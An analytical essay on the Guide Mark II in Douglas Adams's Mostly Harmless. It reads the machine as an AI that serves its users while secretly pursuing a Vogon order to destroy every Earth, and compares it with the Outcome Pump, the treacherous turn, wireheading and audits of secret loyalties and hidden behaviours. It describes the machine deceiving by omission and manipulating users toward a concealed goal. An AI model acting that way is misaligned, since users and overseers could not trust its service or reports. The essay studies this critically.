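# The Guide Mark II in Douglas Adams's Mostly Harmless: a machine that pursues a goal

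## How the machine perceives and arranges events

The Guide Mark II is a machine in *Mostly Harmless* (1992), the fifth novel in Douglas Adams's comic science fiction series *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The series takes its name from an electronic guidebook for people travelling cheaply through space. In the first novel the Vogons, a species of alien bureaucrats, demolish the Earth, and the hero, Arthur Dent, escapes with Ford Prefect, one of the guidebook's travelling researchers. By the time of *Mostly Harmless*, a Vogon-run company called InfiniDim Enterprises has bought the guidebook's publisher and developed a new edition, the Guide Mark II. It perceives every possible universe and arranges events so that chosen outcomes occur. It helps the people who hold it while working towards an end they don't know about, the destruction of every version of the Earth.

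The machine explains itself at length only once, in chapter 17. Random, Arthur's teenage daughter, has taken a parcel that he told her not to open to a cave on the planet Lamuella. The black disc inside it unfolds into a talking bird, which tells her how it works. In chapter 18, Ford, who smuggled the machine away from its makers, explains it to Arthur. Nearly everything in the novel about the mechanism comes from these two conversations, and neither speaker seems very reliable. The bird describes itself as omniscient, omnipotent and extremely vain, and leaves Random to work out how much of that is true. Ford has just come round from two blows to the head. Still, their accounts are consistent, and both begin with the machine's senses.

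### Perception without filters

Before explaining anything, the bird calibrates its voice to Random's hearing. It speaks at an ordinary pitch, then a high one, then a very deep one, asking each time whether she can hear. After a silence, during which it has evidently gone on talking, it remarks that she obviously couldn't hear that. It puts her hearing "between 20 and 16 KHz". The 20 should be in hertz, since human hearing runs from roughly 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. The bird then settles on a light tenor and notes that, since the upper harmonics don't bother her, it can use them as data channels, which puts its own traffic beyond the range she can hear.

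The bird tests Random's sight and sense of time in the same way. It asks how many of it she can see while the air fills with interlocking birds, which then shrink to an endless tunnel. It gives the answer to a sum about oranges and lemons before it sets the sum, and gathers from her confusion which way she thinks time flows. It then holds perfectly still and asks whether it is going backwards. She says no, although it was going backwards in time. From this the bird concludes that Random moves freely in three dimensions of space, travels in a straight line through time, and stays rooted to one spot in a fifth dimension, which is probability. It advises her not to ask about dimensions 13 to 22.

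The bird perceives everything but still has to ask questions, perhaps because it perceives every possible listener, with every possible pair of ears, equally, and must find out which of them is standing in the cave. The bird calls this "homing in on the right dimensional matrix". Adams never spells this out, and he may only have wanted a joke about setting up new equipment.

Next, the bird uses the rain for a demonstration. Random looks out at the downpour and sees no shapes in it. A thin beam fans out from the bird's eyes, and where it hits the falling drops she sees a flat sheet of light, bright enough to look solid. The bird has only lit certain drops at certain moments. When it does the same with ultraviolet light, she sees nothing. She can therefore see something that isn't there or miss something real, and her senses make that selection before she has any say in it.

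Random announces that she is bored, and the bird puts up a giant image of her father in the rain, looking startled. Two miles away, Arthur has stopped, startled by seeing this same image, so the image shows a reaction that it caused. Adams doesn't comment on this loop, but the machine will shortly do something similar on a larger scale with a spaceship. The image also makes Arthur, who had been walking the wrong way, turn towards the cave.

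When a woman steps out of a spacecraft and Random recognises her mother, the bird tells her that the woman is another part of her mother's extent along the probability axis, the dimension along which different versions of the same world lie. Viewed along that axis, the Earth looks like a string of sausages with many missing, because at many points the planet does not exist. The bird explains that Random's universe seems vast to her only because she perceives it through filters, which the bird's makers did not give the bird.

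Ford calls this Unfiltered Perception and insists that the idea was not complicated: "It was just a question of leaving a bit out." InfiniDim left out of a consumer product the filter that ordinary minds need to function. According to a parenting manual quoted in Chapter 15, all conscious beings eventually learn to filter, to protect themselves from contemplating the chaos they live in.

Ford then tells Arthur that the bird must exist in all possible universes, because it can perceive them all. This is the doubtful step in his argument, since an astronomer can perceive a galaxy without being in it, and Arthur agrees only with an "Ish". The inference is more plausible given the novel's own account of what a universe is. In chapter 3, the old Guide says that universes are not things but ways of looking at the Whole Sort of General Mish Mash, which anyone may slice as they please. If living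 in one universe amounts to looking at the Mish Mash through one set of filters, then a viewer with no filters is not confined to any one universe, and it is fair to call it "present in all of them". But the same passage adds that the Mish Mash doesn't exist either, so it is weak support for Ford's inference.

Being present does not by itself give the machine power. Ford says that its smallest move "has the power of a virus" and can spread through space, time and a million other dimensions. Chapter 3 has already linked a small event to a large one. A neutrino strikes an atom in a gene, a clover plant grows an extra leaf, and the version of the Earth on which this happens is one that the Vogons did not demolish. How the leaf is connected to the planet's survival is still a research question, number 4,763,984,132 on a university's list of priorities. A machine that could see every such connection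 would need to do very little. Ford also compares the machine's effect to a computer program in which one key instruction sets off everything else, with functions calling themselves and brackets opening endlessly, and he asks where the final "end if" is. In Chapter 24 the brackets close. Both comparisons are good, but the novel never explains how a move made in one universe crosses into another.

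### From the wish back to its causes

When Random asks how they will get a lift to Earth, the bird answers, "Reverse engineering." The phrase normally means taking a finished product apart to learn how it was made, and Adams uses it in roughly that sense in chapter 8. The bird uses it in a stronger sense, in which the user decides what she wants and, the bird says, "I then merely make sure that it has already happened." Ford calls this temporal reverse engineering.

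Ford's own case shows this best. At the end of chapter 14, he has packed up the machine and posted it out of the building, armed Vogons are coming through the door, and he is uneasy about how neatly his day has gone. He jumps out of a thirteenth-floor window, partly because he has no other way out and partly, the narrator says, "in a spirit of scientific enquiry". He fell into the open cockpit of a passing jetcar, as chapter 18 reveals. It was open because the pilot had hit the wrong button while trying to change tracks on the stereo and ejected himself. Arthur sarcastically suggests that Ford crept into the car the night before and set it to play the pilot's least favourite track. Ford did not, but "oddly enough, somebody else did". The chain of events behind that person's act goes a long way back, to Ford finding the new Guide.

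Somebody tampered with the stereo the night before Ford first saw the machine. When they met, it offered him its services and he declined. It said that it would serve him anyway and already had. Ford never made a wish. His jump was a sound but dangerous experiment. Under ordinary luck he would almost certainly have died, so his survival is strong evidence that something was arranging his luck. He doesn't tell Arthur how he then traced the chain of events back to the Guide.

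The bird leads Random to make a wish. When she asks in exasperation whether they can go home now, it responds to the word "home" by showing her the Earth and asking whether she would like to go and see it for herself. She says she wants a ship to take her there, and one is already coming down almost on top of her.

The ship is Ford's, and its arrival depends on events that began years earlier. Ford has come to Lamuella to collect the parcel, which he had addressed to himself in Arthur's care. He couldn't find the village in the dark because the planet has no navigation signals, so he steered for the one faint signal he picked up, which came from Arthur's old copy of the Guide. That copy had been lying where Arthur's ship crashed years before, until Random found it that same night and carried it to the cave. She was near the wreck only because she wanted to open the parcel somewhere her father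 wouldn't follow. Ford's ship is an RW6, a model Random has seen only in magazines. He got it through an arrangement between his credit card and the Guide's central computer, so the company that made the machine has in effect paid for it.

All of these causes were in place before Random spoke, and she had caused several of them herself. The machine is also a cause, since Ford would never have come if the parcel had held something else.

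The bird had told Random that a pilot may think he has any of a million reasons for stopping to pick her up, but the real reason is that the bird has determined that he will. This explains the same act at two levels, the pilot's motives and the bird's plan. The jetcar pilot really did dislike the music, and Ford really did want his parcel. Nobody in either chain acts under compulsion or out of character, so a suspicious person could question them all and find nothing wrong. Only the whole chain looks odd. Events are less tidy than the bird's description, because Ford doesn't give Random a lift. She hits him with a rock, he begs her not to take the ship, and she hits him again and takes it, which gets her the ship to Earth she asked for.

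### Choosing among histories

An ordinary planner, such as a person or a chess program, picks the available action *a* that gives the highest probability of reaching its goal, P(goal | *a*). It can't choose anything else about the world. This method is nearly useless to Random on Lamuella. Few ships pass through the sector in a year, so her chance of a lift stays close to zero whether she waits, shouts or lights a fire.

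The Guide Mark II works as if it selected among whole histories. Let *h* stand for a complete course of events, past and future, with everybody's moods and mistakes included. The machine fixes the goal and takes a history according to P(*h* | goal). A complete history either contains the goal or doesn't, so the arithmetic is simple:

P(*h* | goal) = P(*h*) / P(goal) if the goal happens in *h*, and 0 if it does not.

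Histories without the goal drop out. Those that remain keep their proportions to one another and grow until they fill the whole space.

The numbers in this example are invented, since the novel gives none. Suppose Random can reach the Earth in three ways, with prior chances of 60, 30 and 10 in a million, which add up to 100 in a million, or one in ten thousand. Suppose also that somebody wants a further result, *f*, and that only the route by Ford's ship brings it about.

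| Invented route | Chance beforehand | With arrival fixed | With arrival and *f* fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing freighter stops for her | 60 in a million | 60% | 0% |
| Ford lands and loses his ship | 30 in a million | 30% | 100% |
| A survey ship makes a forced landing | 10 in a million | 10% | 0% |
| No lift | 999,900 in a million | 0% | 0% |

Random reaches the Earth in both of the right-hand columns, so she gets her wish either way, and that is likely the only thing she will check. Ford's ship turns up 30% of the time without the extra condition and every time with it. A single arrival by that route is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the condition is there, which would give her only weak evidence of it. Three separate wishes, each granted by a route that had only a 30% share, would be stronger evidence, since chance alone would produce such a run less than 3% of the time.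 But she could count the cases only if she already had some idea what *f* was.

This account says "as if" because the novel leaves room for another mechanism. Ford says that the bird "collapses waveforms selectively at will", which does sound like selection. In quantum mechanics, a measurement turns several possible results into one, with odds that the theory fixes and the experimenter cannot choose, so "at will" is where the joke departs from the physics. But Ford also talks of small moves that spread like a virus, which suggests a machine that reaches into last Tuesday, changes a setting on a stereo and lets events run. That machine would be an ordinary planner with perfect foresight and the ability to act on the past. It could take any route and would have no reason to keep to the proportions of 60, 30 and 10. Under either mechanism, the user gets her wish and the extra condition is equally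 easy to add.

### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky published fifteen years after the novel, describes an imaginary device that does exactly what the formula says. This "Outcome Pump" contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the specified outcome is heads, a coin connected to the pump comes up heads. The pump can also reset a history with some probability between zero and one. If *r*(*h*) is the chance that the pump resets a history *h*, the chance of ending up in that history is proportional to P(*h*) × (1 − *r*(*h*)). With a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times out of 100. If *r* is zero for histories where the goal happens and one for all others, the chance of ending up in *h* is P(*h* | goal).

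Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, invented the pump to show how a wish goes wrong. In his example, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you identify her from a photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also steers away from any future in which somebody presses its Emergency Regret Button, so a burning beam falls on you before you can reach it. If you rule out explosions, she drops from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because each patch closes one path and leaves the others open when you haven't told the pump about her life, her health, her state of mind or the family dog.

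The essay mentions neither Adams nor the novel, and I know of no evidence that one led to the other. Stories about wishes that come true in the wrong way are far older than both, and the essay refers to genies. The two devices work in a similar way. In a later essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the pump as something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". The Guide Mark II does this to the past as well as the future.

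That reach is one difference between the Guide and the pump. In the fire example, everything happens after the user presses Enter, while the stereo in Ford's jetcar was set the night before he met the Guide. The pump is also limited by its own reliability. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the pump will probably break first, because a breakdown is then the most likely way for the resetting to stop. Suppose the pump has a 1,000 in a million chance of failing by itself, and Random's lift has a 100 in a million chance of arriving. The pump will break about ten times out of eleven. The Guide admits to no such limit. "Anything is possible," it keeps telling Random, who suspects that it is joking.

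The Guide Mark II also differs from the pump in that it can hold a conversation. The pump is not sentient and has no idea what a mother is. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky stresses that the example is about how much information it takes to specify what people value, not about an AI, and that it implies nothing about whether a superintelligence could understand those values. The Guide Mark II talks, reads Random's reactions closely enough to stop waiting for her answers, and finds the word that upsets her most, so its problem is not ignorance of what she meant. Random does reach an Earth that still exists, as she asked. The pump's logic would explain only one thing in the episode, the injury to Ford's head, which happens on the way to the goal and which her wish did not rule out.

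In the formula, the pump conditions only on the user's goal, and harm comes from whatever the user forgot to include in it. The Guide Mark II can also have a second condition, which someone other than the user can set.

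## Whose goal the machine serves

In chapter 18, Ford asks who the bird is "really doing it for". He has just mentioned seeing Vogons at the Guide's offices when the noise of a migrating herd interrupts him, and the conversation moves on without an answer. The novel has three candidates for the machine's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. It could be working for whoever is holding it, for the people at InfiniDim Enterprises who mean to sell it, or for the Vogons, the bureaucrats who run InfiniDim and who demolished one version of the Earth in the first novel.

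### The user, the company and the order

The evidence that the bird serves its user is mostly what it tells Random. It says that it is her Guide and that she decides what she wants, and the ship she asks for arrives at once. By the time the hatch opens, she thinks of the bird as hers. But Ford turned down its services and got them anyway, and a servant nobody can dismiss is probably working for somebody else. Neither of them seems to have asked the bird whom it serves. Random demands to know what it is, and Ford puts his question to Arthur.

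In chapter 6, Vann Harl, the Guide's new editor-in-chief, tells Ford that InfiniDim will save on manufacturing because "we sell one Guide billions and billions of times", to well-off travellers in different futures. A mock-up poster on the sealed thirteenth floor says that the Mark II is coming soon to a dimension near you. So at least some people at InfiniDim think the Mark II is a product, and Harl gives no sign of knowing about any other purpose. If the machine was meant to make sales for the company, it failed. Nobody in the novel buys one before it ceases to exist. Its only users are Ford, who steals it, and Random, who opens a package addressed to someone else. Ford also charges the company for a tip to a bar singer that he values at roughly the worth of Switzerland.

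The evidence that the machine serves the Vogons comes in chapter 24. A Vogon captain is waiting at the edge of the solar system with the order to demolish the Earth. He has carried it out once, but he can't tick the box beside it because other Earths keep turning up. The old Guide used to be one of his obstacles. Now, the narrator says, it is "the agency through which everything else would be taken care of". When the captain says "Show me", the bird rises and shows him, whereas it answered Random with another question when she ordered it to explain itself.

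The narrator stays close to the captain's point of view in this passage and includes his grumbles, so it is evidence only of what he believes. But events in the novel support that belief, and he ticks the box in chapter 25.

Even the captain is not quite the end of the chain. His immediate superior gave him the paper long ago, and he refers any doubts to others, who can refer them to others in turn. A monument on the Vogons' abandoned home planet is inscribed with the message that the buck stops "there", with an arrow pointing into the fog. Nobody in this chain seems to want the Earth gone. The captain is the machine's principal in the sense that he gives it instructions, but its work really serves to complete a form that has an empty box on it.

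### Whether the machine gathers the survivors

The order concerns a planet, but the last scene also brings five particular people together in a London club: Arthur, Ford, Random, Random's mother Trillian, and Tricia McMillan, the version of Trillian who didn't go off into space with an alien she met at a party. The narrator comes close to saying that this is deliberate. The captain partly blames the empty box on a few individuals who, in the narrator's words, "continually refused to be where they were supposed to be", and he expects the Guide to deal with them too, so removing them is part of the aim as he understands it.

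The idea that the bird steered them into one room is an inference, but a fairly good one. Arthur has long had reason to believe that he can't die until somebody has shot at him in a place called Stavromula Beta. The club's matchbooks carry the name Stavro Mueller and the word Beta. Anyone who wanted Arthur dead had to get him there first, and Random, who has a gun from Ford's ship, fires it there. Trillian can come because the war she had gone to report on was called off when a reconnaissance ship failed to turn up. That ship's crew, the amnesiac Grebulons, now have their guns pointed at the Earth.

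This reading has a gap, because Fenchurch, the woman Arthur loved, isn't at the club. She vanished in a hyperspace accident before he reached Lamuella, and the novel leaves open whether the machine was involved. The narrator also never names the individuals the captain has in mind. Nothing in the text contradicts the view that only Arthur and Trillian matter to the captain and that the others simply followed them in.

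### A succession of users

Ford thinks the machine passes from one user to the next. The trouble with having it, he says, is that "you think that you are the one it's working for". Everything went smoothly for him until he met Random and her rock, and then he no longer had a part in the plan. He thinks Random is next, and that things will go well for her until she has done whatever she is supposed to do, when she will be finished too.

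This predicts Random's story quite accurately. She gets a ship, reaches an Earth that still exists and lands in Regent's Park. She then meets a woman with her mother's face who has never seen her before, and by the end of the evening she is waving a gun around and screaming that she doesn't fit anywhere. Nobody in that scene mentions the bird, which was with the captain in chapter 24.

Ford is less accurate about himself. After Random leaves him bleeding on Lamuella, he and Arthur ride the migrating animals through a gap in space and come out next to a bar, where a singer gives Ford a spaceship. The payment system rejects his enormous bill a couple of times, then abruptly accepts it. In London he finds somewhere to park, a hotel that honours his card and a television with Random on it. Some of this has an ordinary explanation, since Ford has rigged the company's computer to approve his expenses.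 But his earlier luck had ordinary explanations too, and all of the later luck leads to the club. It looks as if the machine no longer needed him as a carrier but still needed him to bring Arthur.

### Why refusal fails

Ford does most of what a careful person could do. He declines the machine's help, gets it away from its makers, and posts it to Arthur, the one man he can trust to be too boring to open it. As he expects, Arthur points out that the parcel is addressed to Ford and leaves it on a shelf, but Ford doesn't know that Arthur has a daughter.

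A machine that arranges causes to produce an outcome can use a person's refusal as easily as their consent. Ford's distrust of his new Guide sent it to Random, whereas he might have kept it if he had been delighted with it. Doing the opposite of what serves the machine's goal would work only if he knew the goal, and deciding by coin toss wouldn't help either, because the machine can foresee how the coin will land.

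Trillian's better information doesn't save anybody. She reaches the club knowing that the Grebulons are about to do something misguided, and she tells everyone to leave immediately. Arthur tells them all to relax. As far as he knows, he hasn't been to Stavromula Beta yet, so he thinks anyone near him must be safe.

### Misaligned with whom

A machine is misaligned with a person or group when its goals differ from theirs. The Guide Mark II is misaligned with some but not others, so it makes little sense to call it misaligned without saying with whom.

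| Party | What they want | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| The Vogon captain | A tick in the box | A tick in the box |
| InfiniDim's sales staff | One Guide, sold billions of times | No sales and no Guide |
| Ford | To stay alive and be rid of the machine | His life, until the last evening |
| Random | A home | A lift to Earth |
| The people of the Earth | Nobody asks them | Destruction, in every version |

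Of the characters in the table, the machine is aligned only with the captain. Random's case comes closest to a misunderstanding, because she asked for transport when she wanted somewhere to belong. But the bird had spent part of the evening talking to her about home, so it almost certainly knew the difference.

The Guide deceives Random mainly by leaving things out. It tells her outright that she must work out how much of its account of itself is true. In chapter 17 it even shows her part of the plan, though she has no way of knowing what she is looking at. The image of her mother's double is Tricia arriving at the Grebulons' base, where she writes the program their leader uses to calculate the horoscope that prompts him to fire on the Earth.

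This makes the machine a much better example of a hidden objective, a goal its users do not know it is pursuing, than of an invention that escapes its makers. More exactly, it has what AI researchers call a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use the term for a model that covertly advances a particular principal's interests while seeming to operate normally. They found that auditors did better at detecting a secret loyalty when they knew who the principal was, but still not well.

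Ford tells Arthur that "clearly nobody understood what was being unleashed", and he would include the makers in that. The behaviour of InfiniDim's armed Vogons gives him some support. They try to kill him before he has found the machine, which would be odd if they knew that the plan needed a thief. But their rockets also help him reach it. The first breaks the window he jumps through in an earlier escape, before his leap from the thirteenth floor, and blows out the flying robot he grabs as he falls. The second throws them both up towards the thirteenth floor, where the machine is. The guards can therefore be useful to the plan without knowing about it. Ford himself observes in chapter 14 that a Vogon's left hand doesn't always know what the right is doing, and that the right is often hazy about it too.

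He is also talking mainly about the marketing and accounting departments, and he knows nothing of the captain's ship. The captain knows what the machine is for, though probably not how it works, so "hardly anybody understood" would be about right. It is uncertain how much control the captain has, because he never asks the machine to do anything it isn't already doing, and nobody finds out whether it would stop if he told it to.

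### Malevolence or indifference

Summaries of the series sometimes describe the machine as malevolent, and its manner is sinister. Its first word to Ford is "PANIC". Colin, the flying security robot that Ford has rewired to be permanently happy, cowers in a corner near it. It is also unkind to Random, returning to the subject of home twice after she has screamed that she hasn't got one.

Still, malevolence means wanting harm for its own sake, and a malevolent machine with this much power would probably do some harm that its task doesn't require. Such harm is hard to find. The villagers of Lamuella are unhurt after their night with it, and Random causes Ford's injuries. Its advice to "PANIC" is sound under the circumstances. On the captain's ship, the bird has an appreciative audience but doesn't gloat or speak at all.

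The narrator never reports the bird's thoughts, so malice remains possible, but indifference explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. It also matches the captain, who is supposed to do his job without worrying about where it leads. Indifference is harder to spot from outside than cruelty, which might show in small things, because an indifferent machine can be perfectly helpful to anybody it has no reason to hurt.

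### Comparisons with AI research

Two older ideas about advanced AI are worth comparing with the novel. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to pursue its own final goals. In his illustration, researchers test a young AI in a closed environment, find its behaviour excellent and let it out.

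The Guide Mark II resembles Bostrom's AI in that its good service is no evidence of good aims and the harm comes at the end. But it doesn't have to wait until it is strong enough to act, since it was already arranging Ford's luck before they met. It doesn't need to earn anyone's trust either, because Ford lets it out while distrusting it completely. Bostrom's AI behaves well to get the chance to pursue its goal, whereas the Guide is already pursuing its goal when it saves Ford and fetches a ship for Random. The Guide eventually turns against its users, on its makers' instructions.

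*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, among other drives, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies. This fits the Guide badly. It accumulates nothing for itself, and when the last Earth is destroyed it has "crumpled out of all possibility" without any sign of resistance. A reasonable explanation is that self-protection is useful only while there is something left to do. The Vogons could also have removed the drive, but nothing in the novel supports this.

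Recent experiments come closer to Ford's problem of discovering a purpose that a helpful machine doesn't mention. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some were fairly harmless, such as flattering the user, but one was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. The researchers combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models.

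An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write varied passages for the target model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%.

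These investigators had several advantages over Ford. They knew there was something to find. They ran each combination of model and tools 16 times, while Ford gets one attempt. Some of their tools let them look at the model's internal activity, although the best results came from tools that didn't. Most importantly, the model had no influence over the investigator's life outside the conversation, whereas the Guide has arranged the events of the day on which Ford investigates it.

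Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigators, like Ford, could turn up evidence more easily than they could form the right hypothesis from it. One of the models cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that read the model's internals pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Ford has noticed his suspicious luck, worked out that the bird serves somebody else, and seen Vogons in the building. He knows what Vogons did to the Earth, yet in chapter 23 he flies there to look for the bird.

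## How the machine has been interpreted

Almost nobody who writes about Adams and artificial intelligence mentions the Guide Mark II. The usual example is Deep Thought, the computer in the first novel that takes seven and a half million years to calculate that the answer to life, the universe and everything is forty-two. In *What a Douglas Adams classic can teach us about the age of AI* (March 2026), Vardhan argues that Deep Thought did exactly as instructed and that the fault lay with people who had never framed their question properly. In *Don't Panic, but Douglas Adams Predicted All of This*, krisstgabriel applies the same lesson to people who write prompts for chatbots, and describes Eddie, a relentlessly cheerful shipboard computer, as a forerunner of Microsoft's animated paper clip. The Cautionary Tales podcast episode *Don't Panic! Douglas Adams' Guide to Tomorrow* (2025) treats Adams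 more broadly as a satirist who warned of future dangers, including AI.

Deep Thought makes a good parable about badly framed requests, but it hides nothing from its owners and tells them frankly that they don't know what the question is. An essay on *Mostly Harmless* at the culture website The Solute comes much closer to Random's difficulty. Its writer calls the Guide Mark II an "algorithmic dictator", a machine that "pretends to care for your needs" while taking you where it wants to go. The writer compares it to personalised internet feeds and notes that Adams had described a portable, obnoxious "bird app" well before Twitter. Readings of the machine as a misaligned AI are rare in print, so the case for one has to come mostly from the novel.

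### An early picture of dangerous AI

Adams does offer a theory of what makes machines act. In chapter 6, the narrator describes scientists who programmed a robot to believe that it liked herring sandwiches and put one in front of it. The robot scooped up the sandwich and straightened, which made the sandwich slide off the scoop. It then noticed a herring sandwich on the floor and began again, because it had no capacity to tire of the task. The scientists had discovered boredom, or what boredom is for, and went on to discover happiness. After that, robots no longer needed code for every contingency, because they could work out what to do if they had the capacity to be bored or happy and a few conditions for bringing about each state.

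This is a fair sketch of reinforcement learning, in which a program gets a numerical reward and finds its own ways of earning more. It also has a weakness that worries AI researchers, which Ford exploits. The security robot he catches in his towel is happy when a small charge crosses a chip, and the chip lets the charge through only under certain conditions. For example, the robot likes moving about and particularly likes catching people doing things they shouldn't. Ford pulls out the chip and bridges the gap with a bit of wire. The robot, which he later names Colin, will now be happy whatever happens, and it promptly reports to central control that all is well. Researchers call it wireheading when a system gets its reward directly and no longer has to do what its designers wanted to encourage.

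Colin ought to be useless after this, since a robot that likes everything has no reason to do one thing rather than another. At first that is how it behaves. It drifts about on the ceiling, enjoying the ceiling, and doesn't want to come down. Ford gets it moving by warning that if it stays, somebody will catch it and put the chip back. So Colin doesn't care what happens as long as the wire stays in, and will work quite hard to keep it there. This is much closer to the self-protective drives that Omohundro describes than anything the Guide Mark II does. (Adams isn't strict about it. When Colin meets the new Guide in chapter 12 it seems to be afraid, which the wire should have made impossible.)

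Ford then has Colin spread happiness around the rest of the security network. Colin is to tell the network nothing, only make it feel good enough not to ask. Ford is keeping the building's security system contented while he does something it would object to, which is roughly what the bird will later do to him. Adams has one of his heroes use this trick several chapters before a machine does, which suggests that he was more interested in the trick than in the kind of mind that uses it.

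The Bartledanians in chapter 11 show what happens when people want nothing. They look human but don't breathe, and they play netball without caring who wins. If they are thirsty they fetch a glass of water, and if there isn't any they think no more about it. Arthur reads a Bartledanian novel whose hero does some gardening, plays netball, helps to mend a road and abruptly dies of thirst just before the last chapter. The only explanation is a passing mention of plumbing in the novel's second chapter. Arthur can respect this attitude to the universe but can't live with it, so he leaves.

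The bird's offer to Random, that she decides what she wants, would mean nothing to the Bartledanians, who have no wants. This might not keep them safe, since the machine used Ford even though he made no wish. People with no preferences can't be tempted, but they also wouldn't object to being steered, which might make them easier to use than Ford. Random, who badly wants a home, only shows how the temptation works.

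The novel has robots that pursue whatever satisfies a condition, a robot whose condition Ford has short-circuited, and people with no wants at all. Adams never describes the Guide Mark II as a machine whose condition is the absence of the Earth, though it would be easy to do so. He explains the motives of a melon-sized security robot in detail, but not how anybody put a goal into the most powerful machine in the book. Someone writing mainly about the danger of giving machines goals would probably have explained that.

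His public remarks don't support this reading much either. In an article The Independent published on the same day as the novel, Adams praised the spreadsheet for extending "our ability to perceive the world". He suspected, while admitting he could be entirely wrong, that virtual reality might go further by changing how data reaches our senses, and might give people new ways to grasp the nature of the universe. The bird's demonstration in the rain is very close to this idea. Adams could have hoped for such a thing in a newspaper and still made it sinister in a novel, but in the interview he was looking forward to a milder form of the novel's Unfiltered Perception.

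Adams spoke more cautiously about machines to the magazine The List in *life, the universe and Douglas* (Parr, 1992). He said people think they understand technology because they can press the buttons, but none of them could build the machines they use. He was explaining why Arthur, stranded among people without machines, can only make sandwiches. The point would apply equally well to Random, who can operate the Guide Mark II within minutes but has no idea what it is, though Adams didn't apply it to her. It is Parr who calls the new Guide "sinister, multi-dimensional and cunning" and suggests that it wants to dominate the universe, which goes well beyond anything it does in the book. Adams doesn't discuss the machine in either conversation, and his silence is not evidence that it is or isn't a warning.

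### A satire of business and bureaucracy

The machine's purpose is easier to explain if Adams was writing about organisations. On that reading, a bureaucracy that can't close a file builds a device to close it, and a company sells the device as progress. Bamle's master's thesis on philosophy in the series, *Ethics of Infinite Improbability and the Logic of Jokes*, places the books in the tradition of Menippean satire, which attacks attitudes rather than particular people. The attitude here would be the captain's belief that an order must be carried out because it is an order.

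A long digression in Chapter 12 about Breathe-o-Smart, an office climate control system, supports this reading better than any scene with the bird. The system is far better than mere people at determining what kind of air they want to breathe from one moment to the next. The builders seal all the windows to stop people from spoiling its calculations. When workers ask what happens if they would like a window open, the fitters reply that the new system will make sure they don't. When the workers ask what happens if it breaks down, the fitters say that one of its smartest features is that it "cannot possibly go wrong".

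The system fails in heat waves, and at first a few people suffocate. Then, on one very hot day, the makers announce that it works best in temperate climates, another installation fails, and the evacuated office staff run into a mob of rioting telephone operators. Every window in the city is smashed. Afterwards the law requires office windows that open and a notice for designers on every device, however small. According to the notice, when a thing that cannot possibly go wrong does go wrong, it usually proves "impossible to get at or repair".

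Breathe-o-Smart and the Guide Mark II are both sold as serving people's wishes, and each takes away the means of overruling it. Somebody decided to seal the windows in Breathe-o-Smart buildings, and the Guide's casing has no openings at all. When Ford first finds the disc, its surface is smooth and featureless, so it appears not to carry the compulsory notice. The word "PANIC" then appears on it.

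The digression also explains how Ford, stuck on a ledge outside the thirteenth floor, gets in. The law made somebody convert a rocket-proof window into one that opens, and he slips the catch with the credit card that Vann Harl gave him for reviewing restaurants. The narrator remarks that an extraordinary sequence of events had seemed to conspire to get Ford into that room. Since the machine can affect the past, it may have helped cause the riots too, though Adams doesn't say so.

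Breathe-o-Smart is funny because it doesn't work, but the Guide Mark II works perfectly. Adams usually mocks companies for selling things that fail and then arguing with the customer, and here the customer has no such complaint. If the machine is satire, its target must be the order rather than the workmanship. That reading leaves most of chapter 17 unexplained, because a joke about paperwork doesn't need a lonely teenager in a cave or a machine that keeps bringing up the word "home". The writer at The Solute notes that Random is just the sort of young reader who loved the earlier books, and that Adams gives her the new Guide in place of the comforting old one.

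That essay also contrasts the old Guide, rambling and collaborative, with a successor made for one person at a time. The contrast is partly right, but the company had already become most of what Ford hates about it before InfiniDim bought it. As he falls past the office windows in chapter 12, he remembers half a dozen people, a hut on a beach and a great deal of rum, and then the lawyers, accountants and sub-editors who came long before InfiniDim. The old management also cut his fifteen years of research on the Earth to the two words that give the novel its title.

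Bamle conflates the two editions in another way, writing that the Guide turns out to be "primarily a device of manipulation" and not the helpful companion it first seemed. This is true of the Mark II but not of the old copy, which manipulates nobody, although the new machine uses its signal.

### A way to end the series

Many readers have suspected a simpler explanation, that Adams wanted to be rid of his characters and needed a way to do it. He gave them some encouragement in two interviews. In an interview with Coston (1996), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide To Douglas Adams*, he said that a lot of people, himself included, hadn't particularly liked *Mostly Harmless*. He blamed a year of professional and family problems and a death in the family, during which he "had to write a funny book". In the other, reprinted in the posthumous collection *The Salmon of Doubt*, he called it a thoroughly miserable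 year and added, "And, guess what, it was a rather bleak book!"

Nicholas Lezard, in The Guardian, doubted that there was a bleaker work of comic science fiction than *Mostly Harmless*. Edelman (1994), in *Douglas Adams' "Mostly Harmless"*, a review for the Baltimore Evening Sun, found Adams bored and cynical about the whole idea and suspected that he needed the money. Edelman thought the last scene turned from light comedy to misanthropy, as if a puppetmaster had thrown his puppets out of the window in annoyance.

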